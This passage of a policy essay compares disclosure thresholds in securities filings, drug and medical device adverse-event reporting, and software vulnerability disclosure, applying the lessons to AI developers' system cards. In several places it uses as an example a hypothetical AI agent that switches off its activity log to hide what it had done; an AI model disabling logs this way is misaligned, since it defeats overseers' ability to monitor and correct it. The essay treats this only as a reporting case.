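Even precise information can go unnoticed in a long document. Annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared every annual and quarterly filing by American companies from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's earlier filings. Buying shares in companies that had barely changed their text and betting against those that had changed it a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk, or more than 22% a year. Changes in the text also predicted later earnings, bad news and bankruptcies.

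Cohen and colleagues found that changes to the risk factors were among the most informative changes in the filings. But share prices reacted only months after the filings came out, when the same information emerged through news or earnings. Under a disclosure-relative threshold, these companies would not have had to report anything more, because they had already disclosed the problem, even though investors as a group had not noticed it.

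*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* (2015) found a faster reaction. Companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had worse share returns around the filing date than companies that did not, and were later more likely to suffer a sharp fall in earnings. The reaction was probably faster because a quarterly update contains only what has changed, whereas an annual report mixes a new risk with thousands of words of old text. *Lazy Prices* also covers quarterly filings and measures changes anywhere in the text, so the comparison between the two papers is imperfect, but it favors reporting changes in a separate document.

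Repeated text can make changes easier to see, but only if somebody compares the documents. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* reports that about 80% of the wording on strategy and risk in more than 23,000 mutual fund filings was the same as the year before, and defends the practice. If a developer rewrote its whole system card for every model, a reader would find it harder to see that a rate had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

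### Whether language models solve the problem

A language model can compare two annual reports in seconds, so buried text should be easier to find than it was in 2014. If investors had made full use of this ability, the profits reported in *Lazy Prices* should have disappeared.

There is a little evidence that they have not. Sun, a student researcher with a trading group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the strategy on data from January 2020 to June 2026. It earned more for its risk than an S&P 500 index fund. This evidence is weak because a test on past data can succeed through luck or the choice of companies, and beating one index fund is not a demanding standard. The test also does not compare the years before and after investors began using language models.

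However, investors seem to have lacked a reason to run text comparisons on thousands of companies, and this may have been a bigger obstacle than technology. Simple programs could already compare two texts in the 1990s, as the three-word method shows. Language models make searching easier and can also judge which changes matter, so a well-staffed agency could reasonably expect to find a precise sentence anywhere in a 300-page system card.

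That weakens the objection to long disclosures but not to vague ones, because neither a person nor a machine can work out the rate of missing logs from a disclosure that omits it.

Language models also make lists cheaper to write. If a model cut the cost of a vague entry in the earlier calculation from $1,000 a year to $100, a developer would save money by listing any behavior it expected more than once in 2,000 years, instead of only those it expected more than once in 200. Lists would therefore get longer while models made them easier to read.

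### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Courts have limited the protection a vague warning gives a company that knows more than it disclosed. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024) explains that some courts read a listed risk as implying that the event has not yet occurred. If it already has, the warning itself may mislead investors.

The SEC has taken a similar view. In 2018 Yahoo's successor company paid $35 million to settle SEC charges. Yahoo had learned in late 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of its users, but for nearly two years it warned in its filings only that such a breach could happen.

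In spring 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside app developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that such failures could harm its business. Its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed shareholders to sue over those reports. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

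Under a pure disclosure-relative threshold, Alphabet would have had a good argument for not reporting the event, since its earlier warning covered it. The court instead asked whether the warning would have misled an investor. A developer that warned of "unexpected actions" after catching its agent switching off the log could face the same question.

The court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook had warned that outsiders could improperly obtain its users' data and that this could damage its business. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data. Facebook argued that its warning was still accurate because nobody yet knew whether the business would suffer, but the court let the claims proceed. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.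 The ruling therefore stands in the western states, and other courts can take a different view.

Both rulings came before any trial, so they decided only that the shareholders' claims could proceed. Companies' lawyers still think the rulings go too far. In *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies*, Eichenberger and Zelichov argue that courts should ask whether a warning is good enough to protect a company from liability, but should not hold the company liable for the warning itself.

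The rulings could also discourage companies from looking for faults, just as the vague listing in the earlier example protects a developer only while the developer knows nothing specific. Alphabet's warning became a problem because Google had found the fault. But Google had strong reasons to look that were unrelated to securities law, so the rulings may have had little effect on its searches.

Some lawyers have responded with more boilerplate, advising companies to open the risk section with a paragraph stating that the section expresses beliefs about the future and makes no factual claims about past events. If courts accept that paragraph, companies will have an easy way around the rulings.

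### Rules against generic warnings

The SEC has tried to shorten the lists directly. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) describes the SEC's 2020 rules as a response to risk factors that were becoming longer and more generic. Companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and put risks that could apply to any company under a separate heading at the end. A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must also add a summary of up to two pages. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* treats the value of this requirement to investors as an open question for experiments.

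The lists do not seem to have become shorter. Eichenberger and Zelichov write that the number and length of risk factors have increased since 2020. This is an observation by two practicing lawyers, and some of the growth reflects new subjects. By 2024, for instance, a fifth of the large companies in the Harvard forum's article disclosed three or more risks related to AI. The increase is not surprising, because the rules changed where companies put generic warnings without making those warnings less useful in court. Adding a two-page summary is little work compared with the legal protection that the other pages might provide.

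SEC chairman Paul Atkins has since suggested changing the incentive as well. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes his suggestions as ideas, not a formal proposal. They include a "general risk repository", a common list of hazards such as natural disasters that companies could refer to instead of repeating. He also suggests a new safe harbor from lawsuits, which would give companies less reason to list every conceivable risk. In *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling*, lawyers at Labaton, a firm that represents investors, object that such changes would move the SEC away from its role as the investors' advocate.

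A common list of risks would shorten filings. Its effect on candor depends on whether an entry in it also protects the company. If it does, every company gets the broadest possible warning without having to write one. Otherwise, lawyers will probably advise companies to keep the same warnings in their own filings. An AI agency could publish a similar list of faults common to all large models, such as inventing facts, so that developers need not describe them again in general terms. To avoid creating an automatic exemption, the agency would have to make clear that the list does not excuse anyone from reporting a serious event.

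## What happens to a hazard once it is listed? Evidence from drugs and medical devices

A warning in an annual report can protect a company in court, but the company still has to report a material event when it happens. Listing a hazard on a drug's label, by contrast, changes the reporting duty. In the United States, a company must urgently report a serious event that is missing from the label, but it can wait months to report one that the label already lists. This makes drug safety the closest working example of a disclosure-relative threshold. The test is called *expectedness*, and an event is expected if the product's reference document already includes it, whether or not any doctor anticipated it.

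The FDA went further with medical devices. For about two decades, it let some manufacturers report well-known problems outside its public database, so the public could not see millions of reports.

### How the American drug rule works

The rule for drugs on the market dates from 1985. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company that hears of harm to a patient goes through five steps:

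1. It reviews the information, whether it came from a doctor, a patient, a study or a journal, and whether or not anybody blames the drug.
2. It decides whether the event was *serious*. Deaths, immediate threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects all count, and so can events that needed treatment to prevent one of these.
3. It checks whether the drug's current label includes the event.
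4. If the event is serious and the label does not include it, the company sends the FDA an alert report within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must also investigate, and it has 15 days to pass on anything new that it learns.
5. Other events go into a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that.

The periodic report contains a separate report on each serious listed event, an analysis of the period's alert reports and a history of what the company has done in response to safety problems. So a listing usually delays a report without canceling it. A quarterly report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, so a listed event may take four months to reach the FDA. For an older drug, the annual report is due 60 days after the anniversary of approval, so the delay can reach 14 months.

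The rules do contain a true but narrow disclosure-relative exemption, under which companies never have to report some listed events. Apart from alert reports, the periodic duty does not cover events from foreign sales, the scientific literature or studies done after approval. If a listed reaction puts a patient in Boston in the hospital, the company eventually sends the FDA a report, but it need not do so if the same thing happens in Brazil.

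### Why a vague label does not cover much

The definition of "unexpected" guards against vague listings. An event related to something on the label still counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label's description. In the regulation's example of severity, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes. In its example of specificity, a stroke caused by a traveling blood clot is unexpected if the label mentions only "cerebral vascular accidents", the general term for strokes.

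Nor can a company argue that anyone who understood the drug's chemistry would have predicted the reaction. The label has to include it.

In the earlier notation, a behavior b is in C(D) only if some entry in D describes something at least as severe and at least as specific as b. This rule would settle the dispute over the AI agent that switches off its activity log. The entry "may take unexpected actions" would not cover that behavior, because it is far less specific than switching off a log. A system card stating that the agent "sometimes fails to write to its log" would not cover an agent that disabled the log to hide what it had done, because that is more severe than failing to write to it.

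The safeguard needs a limit, because every real event is more specific than any description of it. A stroke in a 71-year-old man on a Tuesday is not a new kind of reaction. Drug companies handle this partly by coding events with a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, which determines how finely events are compared. AI developers and agencies have no such shared dictionary, so at least at first they would have to argue about the right level of detail case by case.

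### What evidence a listing requires

The FDA also restricts what a drug company can list. *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) limits the adverse reactions section to events for which there is some basis to believe that the drug is the cause. The more prominent warnings section requires reasonable evidence of a causal link, though not proof. The FDA approves the label, whereas an AI developer writes its system card without anyone's approval. A drug company with new safety evidence may strengthen a warning before the FDA finishes its review, but the FDA can still reject the change.

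European regulators are stricter about drugs in clinical trials, where the temptation to edit the list is greater because the company writes the document itself. The list there is the *reference safety information*, a section of the brochure that the company gives to the trial's doctors. In 2017 the Clinical Trials Facilitation Group, through which national regulators coordinated their work, published guidance on what may go into it:

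- A reaction seen only once should usually stay off the list, unless the company has a very strong case that the drug caused it.
- A death usually counts as unexpected, even if the list contains the same reaction with a milder outcome.
- A change to the list needs the regulators' approval. Until they give it, the company judges events against the old list.

The last condition stops a company from adding a newly discovered reaction to the brochure and then treating the original event as expected. The other conditions prevent it from listing reactions on speculation. The EU's trial regulation also directs companies to consider whether an event adds significant information about the specificity, severity or frequency of a known reaction, so a listed reaction can become reportable again if it becomes more common.

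Once a drug is on the European market, whether a reaction is listed no longer affects the reporting deadline. Companies must report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, and nonserious ones from the EU within 90 days. Since November 2017, these reports have gone to a central database, EudraVigilance.

| Where the event happens | Serious and not listed | Serious and already listed |
|---|---|---|
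| US, drug on the market | Within 15 days | Usually in the next quarterly or annual report |
| EU, drug on the market | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Clinical trial, US or EU | Within 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15, if the company suspects the drug | Generally in an annual summary |

Europe applies a severity threshold to the same products for which the United States applies a disclosure-relative one. The European choice makes sense if software screens the reports first. Regulators screen report databases by comparing how often people report a reaction to one drug with how often they report it to others, and a report of a known reaction is as useful for that comparison as any other. If nobody has to read each report, the argument that familiar ones waste officials' attention is much weaker.

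### Long labels

Drug labels, like risk factors, have a reputation for listing too much. For *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) wrote software to extract the adverse events from every label that was on DailyMed, a federal website, on December 17, 2009. The roughly 5,600 labels listed about 70 events on average, and the longest listed 525.

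Duke and colleagues wanted partly to see whether the FDA's 2006 reform had worked, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*. The agency had added a page of highlights to the label and discouraged "exhaustive lists" of every reported event, however rare or minor. Labels still became more complex, according to Better Health, a medical commentary site. Duke and colleagues warned that the excess information may make doctors understand the important warnings less well.

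The researchers offered more innocent explanations for these numbers than notice-dumping by companies that want to avoid alert reports. Newer drugs go through more rigorous trials, which find more side effects. Popular drugs generate more reports. Psychiatric and neurological drugs have especially long lists, perhaps because their patients already have many symptoms.

Lawsuits are another reason for long labels. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $6.7 million to Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA-approved label already warned of gangrene, but the jury found the warning inadequate because it did not tell staff to avoid the riskier method of injection. After a case like that, a company's lawyers will want more warnings and more detailed ones, whatever the reporting rule is.

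The reporting rule probably gives companies much less reason to lengthen a label than liability does, because listing an event mainly changes when the report is due. If an alert report cost $1,000 to prepare and a routine one $700 (both figures are invented), listing would save $300 per event. A company would have to avoid more than 22,000 alert reports to save as much as Levine's award cost. Label length alone is therefore weak evidence of whether companies are dodging reports. To separate the two motives, a researcher would have to find a change in reporting deadlines that did not affect liability.

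Psychiatric News reported that Duke wanted the FDA to require companies to keep reassessing the evidence for listings without a clear causal link. The rules on what may enter a label do not by themselves remove an entry whose evidence has weakened, so old warnings can remain on labels, as they do in annual reports. In an invited commentary, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo of the UCSF School of Pharmacy called for labels to rank warnings by importance, which would help readers even if the lists did not get shorter.

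### Late reports of new events

A threshold based on novelty is useful only if companies report new events on time. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) checked whether they do, using the FDA's database. Their sample covered January 2004 to June 2014 and included only first reports subject to the 15-day deadline, 1,613,079 in all according to Healio (2015).

Companies missed the deadline for 9.94% of them, or 160,383 reports, of which 40,464 concerned a patient who had died, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). Deaths were more likely to arrive late. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, breaks down the delays:

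| Arrival at the FDA | Reports without a death | Reports with a death |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| More than 90 days | 4% | Almost 6% |

The researchers acknowledged that companies might be spending the extra time verifying deaths. But the rule allows no extra time for that, and it requires a report whether or not the drug caused the death.

These figures probably understate the problem. The sample contains only events that companies had classified as serious and unexpected, so it omits any event that a company wrongly treated as covered by the label. The study therefore cannot show how often companies do this to avoid a deadline. A company can also escape the deadline by classifying an event as less than serious or by misstating the day it first heard of it, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

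It does show that a precise definition doesn't ensure compliance. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports that Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the study, blamed the delays on a lack of consequences. The researchers suggested enforcing the rules more strictly and encouraging doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA. Direct reports would also help with an exemption, because the agency could compare what companies treated as listed with what patients had experienced.

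### When a listed reaction becomes more common

From 1985 to 1997, the FDA required companies to urgently report any significant increase in the frequency of a serious listed reaction. A pure disclosure-relative threshold would miss such increases. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* explained that the requirement was meant to direct attention to the reports most likely to reveal serious safety problems.

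The FDA's *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997) describes how the duty worked and why the agency abolished it. A company periodically compared the latest rate of reports with the rate in the period before. If the rate had at least doubled, after adjustment, the company had 15 working days to inform the FDA. The agency had hoped to catch changes in how doctors used a drug, such as giving it in higher doses, to frailer patients or alongside other drugs that reacted badly with it.

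The reports rarely led to any action. In the few cases where they contributed to action, the FDA concluded that other required reports could have revealed the same problem. The agency also wanted to match new international guidelines, which put increases in frequency into periodic reports. All five public comments supported the change.

The FDA's other reason was that the numbers were unreliable. A rate is the number of events divided by the number of people who took the drug, and companies knew neither. Doctors report only some of the reactions they see, often months late. Companies estimated the number of patients from sales or production, although a pill may sit in a warehouse for months before anyone takes it.

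Report counts can also double by chance, especially when events are rare. Suppose reports of a reaction arrive independently at a constant average rate of four per period. The count will at least double from one period to the next about 22% of the time, if any rise from zero counts as a doubling. With an average of 40 reports, this would happen in fewer than 1% of comparisons. A simple doubling rule therefore produces many false alarms for the rare reactions that regulators worry about most.

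In 2010 the FDA introduced a similar duty for drugs in trials. The company must report any clinically important increase in the rate of a serious suspected reaction over the rate listed in the trial's protocol or brochure. The duty is more workable in trials because the company knows how many people received the drug and follows them closely. AI developers are in a similar position when they count every task their agents perform. The baseline is the rate the drug company listed, so if it listed no rate, there is little to compare the new rate with.

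In 2003, the FDA proposed a category of "always expedited reports" for drugs on the market. Companies would have had to report certain grave reactions, such as acute liver failure, urgently every time, even if the label listed them. This would have added a severity threshold for the worst events that required no statistics. The rule in force in July 2026 has no such category.

### The exemption for known device problems

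The FDA generally requires medical device manufacturers to report each death, serious injury and dangerous malfunction individually, whether or not the label mentions it. By the late 1990s, after scandals over unreported device failures had led to criminal penalties for companies, about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, who ran the office, told KFF Health News that reading so many similar reports was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*). The crying-wolf model would predict roughly this outcome after a sharp increase in penalties.

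The FDA offered Kessler's solution to manufacturers in July 1997, in *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997). Makers of 12 types of device, including catheters, breast implants, dental implants and pacemaker electrodes, could stop filing individual reports of certain events and instead send a table of counts each quarter. The FDA's reason was that these events were already "well known to the FDA". In *Some Manufacturers to Replace MDRs with Summary Reports* (1997), the trade magazine MD+DI expected the offer to eliminate up to 27,000 individual reports a year.

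The program, later called *alternative summary reporting*, had sensible limits. Companies still had to report individually:

- deaths, except those involving mechanical heart valves that had been in place for at least five years;
- events involving the highest-risk class of devices during their first two years on the market;
- single events that seriously injured several people;
- fires and explosions;
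- anything the manufacturer considered unusual.

The FDA could also demand the full report on any event listed in a table, or withdraw the exemption. The agency decided which problems counted as known, and it still received the number of events. This arrangement was much safer than letting a company exempt itself by publishing a sentence about a hazard.

The FDA's alternative summary reporting program expanded over time. Staplers and ventilators were due to join in early 2001, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting*. Shuren, the agency's former device chief, writes in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA granted 108 exemptions in all to individual manufacturers, often for problems that the product's label already described. The list of devices was public at first, but by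 2019 the FDA would not give journalists a complete list.

The program may also have reduced what companies learned about their own products. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000) replaced the quarterly counts with one line of codes for each event, which gave the agency more detail. It also introduced the code "Device problem already known - no evaluation will be performed." Companies still had a general duty to investigate complaints, but they could use this code when they did not test the device. If an old failure had a new cause, they would not learn of it from a device they had not tested. Listing a hazard can therefore discourage companies from investigating it further, because a new case with a familiar label seems already explained.

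### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it in one movement. If it cuts a large blood vessel and fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes.

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up during an operation and searched the FDA's public database, MAUDE, for similar cases, but found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. His search had found nothing because manufacturers had been sending most stapler reports to the summary program, which was not public. In 2016 that program received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the public database received 84.

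The totals for a longer period are less lopsided. The FDA counted nearly 110,000 reports about staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018, more than 56,000 of which had never been public, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks the total down into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. The deaths were public all along, but surgeons lacked reports of the much larger number of failures that had not killed anyone and could have served as a warning.

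The exemption also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, which owned the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemption until July 2017. Ethicon, the other large manufacturer, said it never had. A hospital comparing the two brands in the public database would have seen a partial count for Medtronic and what may have been a full count for Ethicon. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors a printout of the public reports alone. Trends also became misleading when exemptions ended. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended, and someone reading only the database could easily have concluded that the product had suddenly become dangerous.

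The FDA had the reports, so secrecy does not fully explain the delay in reclassifying staplers. One of its officials, S. Lori Brown, used them in a 2004 journal article, which counted more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of the exemption and cited 112 earlier deaths as a reason for concern. Staplers stayed in the lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors, until after journalists exposed the program in March 2019. An advisory panel recommended stricter classification that May, and the FDA had reclassified the devices by October 2021.

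In this case, a confidential report to an agency did not substitute for publication. The agency did little with the information, and surgeons and outside engineers, who might have pressed for action, did not know it existed. Even Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the program. It is harder to say how many injuries publication would have prevented. Nobody knows how many times surgeons fired staplers over those years, so a failure rate can't be calculated even from the full count, and some surgeons would have kept using the devices because they shorten operations.

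### How much was hidden

KFF Health News found that at least 1.1 million incidents had entered the nonpublic database since 2016. The FDA began closing the program in 2017 and said it had revoked most of the exemptions that year. In May 2019 it announced that it would end the program within weeks (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*).

In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implanted defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, and published the data. The FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* reports a total of over 6 million events from 1999 to April 2019.

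Some of these reports were probably as dull as the agency had thought. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million, but about 10% of Americans have diabetes, as Medical Device Network notes, so many failures are unsurprising. Others mattered more. More than 350,000 reports concerned apparent injuries from breast implants, according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists that had reported on the program the year before. Both devices qualified for the same exemption because their problems were familiar, so familiarity is a poor guide to a problem's importance.

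Summary reporting had also spread beyond this program. Makers of pelvic mesh could file a single public injury report with a nonpublic spreadsheet attached, and one spreadsheet contained 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Makers of some heart devices could do the same with deaths recorded in medical registries. One filing covered 297 deaths. These exemptions were a way to avoid duplicate paperwork and had little to do with whether a problem was well known. But anyone counting entries in the database would have counted each filing once.

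### The replacement program

The FDA still accepts summaries of device malfunctions, under a program it started in August 2018. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) argues that summaries can help officials and the public see trends. The program keeps this advantage of earlier summary reporting but drops the features that did the most harm.

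| | Alternative summary reporting (1997–2019) | Voluntary malfunction summary reporting (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | Companies could summarize many of them | Individual report |
| Deaths | Individual report, except for some heart valves | Individual report |
| Malfunctions of a new kind | Individual report if the manufacturer considered the event unusual | Individual report the first time |
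| New products | Individual reports for two years, for the highest-risk class | Generally ineligible until the product category is two years old |
| What the public sees | Nothing at first; quarterly totals from 2017 | A description of the problem and the number of events |
| Who can join | Companies with the FDA's approval | Any maker of an eligible type of device, unless the FDA objects |

The FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* requires a company to file a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem, which makes it difficult to hide a bad model among good ones. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the company must also go back to filing individual reports if the malfunction is the subject of one of the two more serious classes of recall, or if the FDA decides that a public health problem requires them. A known problem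 can therefore lose its exemption when there is new evidence that it is dangerous.

Manufacturers disliked the link to recalls, and some told the FDA that it might discourage voluntary recalls because a recall would bring back the paperwork. Testing raises the same concern about penalizing useful behavior, but the penalty is smaller for recalls because the company must report the malfunctions either way.

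Critics think the program is too broad. It opened with more than 5,600 eligible types of device, including mechanical heart valves and some pacemakers. Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the program another example of a flawed oversight system. The FDA has kept it and issued further guidance in August 2024. Registry exemptions also remain, but the FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* states that releasable information submitted under any exemption now goes into the public database. The number of reports has kept growing despite the summaries. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts it at more than two million a year and says the data will move to a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, during 2026.

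The clause on new kinds of malfunction comes closest to a disclosure-relative threshold. A malfunction is new if nobody has reported it to the FDA over the life of the device, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Rule on Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. After one individual report of an actual failure, the company can summarize later cases. A general warning in the instructions does not allow it to do so. The company still has to decide whether the next failure is of the same type, and a stapler that jams for a new reason can look much like one that jams for the old reason.

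## Do known-issue lists weaken the finding and fixing of flaws? Evidence from software security

When someone reports a fault, software companies, like the stapler makers, must judge whether they already know about it. Outside researchers find many of the flaws that attackers could use, and the company's judgment can decide whether the researcher gets paid and whether anyone fixes the flaw.

### How outsiders report flaws

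A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and waits for a fix before publishing. This practice, called *coordinated disclosure*, keeps the details from attackers until customers can protect themselves. In its original form, it also lets the company decide how long the wait lasts.

A publicly known software flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that companies, customers and security software can all refer to the same flaw. Many software makers assign the numbers for their own products. Having a CVE number for a flaw does not exempt anyone from any obligation.

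Many companies also run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but generally only new ones. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, offer money for "novel vulnerabilities". A company can refuse to pay because another researcher reported the flaw first (a *duplicate*), because its staff already knew about it (a *known issue*) or because the product is working as designed (*intended behavior*). A bounty therefore works like a disclosure-relative threshold, except that novelty determines whether the finder is paid, and the company may treat a flaw as already known even if it has never published it.

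Suppose a researcher spends $1,000 worth of time on a search that has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and the bounty is $10,000. The expected profit is 0.2 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $1,000. If the company would refuse to pay for half of such flaws because it already knew about them, the expected profit falls to zero, and a researcher who cares only about money will look elsewhere. A precise public list helps because the researcher can skip the listed flaws and search for others. A private list doesn't make this possible, and neither does a public one with very broad entries.

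### Whether publication speeds up fixes

A company that can keep a flaw secret has less reason to hurry than its customers would like. Suppose that fixing a flaw within t days costs the company K/t, that customers lose h for each day without a fix, and that the company bears a share a of their loss. Its cheapest choice is to finish after

t = √(K / (a × h)) days.

If K is $900,000 and h is $1,000, a company that bore the whole loss would take 30 days to fix the flaw. A company that bore 1/36 of the loss would take 180 days, and the combined cost to the company and its customers would rise from $60,000 to $185,000. A deadline that made this company finish the fix in 90 days would reduce the combined cost to $100,000. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* analyzes a more complex version of this problem, in which a planner chooses how long to protect the company from publication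 of the flaw.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has imposed such a deadline for years. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously used coordinated disclosure without deadlines for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and companies never fixed some of the flaws. Now the team publishes the technical details after 90 days if there is no fix, or 30 days after a fix that arrives in time. A company with a fix almost ready can get up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the deadline to seven days.

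From February 2015 to July 2025, the team tracked 1,927 flaws under these rules. Companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, so 97% had a fix before the details became public. One company became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

This is fairly good evidence that deadlines speed up fixes, though it comes from the team that sets them and has no comparison group. The team acknowledges that some companies have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

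Older data are harder to interpret. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to test how publication affects attackers and the companies that issue fixes. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, replotted patch times that members of the same group had collected for 2001 to 2003. The raw curves did not support the popular belief that publication speeds up fixes. But raw comparisons can mislead, because if researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first, private reporting will seem to produce faster fixes than it does.

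Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Project Zero argues that the effect is small because few flaws are still unfixed at the deadline and turning a technical report into a working attack takes considerable skill. The second reason has probably weakened as language models have become better at this work.

Project Zero also publishes a flaw's technical details immediately if the company declines to fix it, along with its own assessment of the company's response. A company therefore cannot dismiss a report as harmless and still expect secrecy. The team says this policy has led companies to assess its reports much more carefully.

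### Announcing a flaw before the fix

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it. The announcement names the company and product and gives the dates of the report and deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The announcements are mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. A chipmaker may fix a flaw months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers, and the early notice lets phone makers know to ask for it.

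The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Willis concedes that the policy change may bring unwelcome attention to companies whose software nobody else builds on.

So far, a public entry has not guaranteed a fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists 46 flaws reported in 2026 whose 90-day deadlines had passed by November 3. Companies had closed 40 (87%), three of them slightly late. Of the six still open, one was a Samsung flaw two days past its deadline. The other five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) includes three flaws that took about 200 days to fix.

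The sample is small, and the flaws may be harder to fix than earlier ones, so the sample can't show whether early notice helps. But an entry that names only a product and a date gives customers little to complain about.

### The Linux kernel's long list

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most servers, is a test of what happens when a known-issue list becomes very long. Since 2024, its developers have assigned their own CVE numbers, giving one to any bug fix they identify that might matter for security. They do this because, according to their policy, "almost any bug might be exploitable to compromise the security of the kernel".

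Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports that Linux had 2,308 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel version rose from about 500 in the 6.x series to nearly 2,000 by September. According to a Phoronix article quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), the surge comes from people using AI models to search the code, and most of the flaws are minor and in old or obscure drivers.

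In July the project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, suggested that this was "malicious compliance", or following a rule so literally that it defeats the purpose. In the same discussion, Jan Schaumann said that reviewing every CVE was no longer workable for large organizations. In Schaumann's experience, most of them updated only when a flaw caused enough alarm, and then usually in a panic.

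The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that companies should install every update, as Android does for billions of devices. Those that cannot can use software to compare the files each CVE affects with the files they use. On a normal system, that leaves about 10% of CVEs, which at the rate of early 2026 would be about nine a week instead of 89. The July burst was a backlog that had been open to public review for weeks while Kroah-Hartman was away at conferences and on vacation.

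The defense is convincing but limited. A company can discard 90% of the list automatically because each entry is specific enough to match against the company's own system. It could do the same with a long system card if each entry named the model version, the tools and the conditions that produce a behavior.

Unlike notice-dumping, the kernel list also has entries that come with fixes and don't excuse the developers from anything. A customer who gives up reading the list can still install the latest version. If an AI developer publishes a thousand behaviors it has not fixed, its customers have no fixed version to install.

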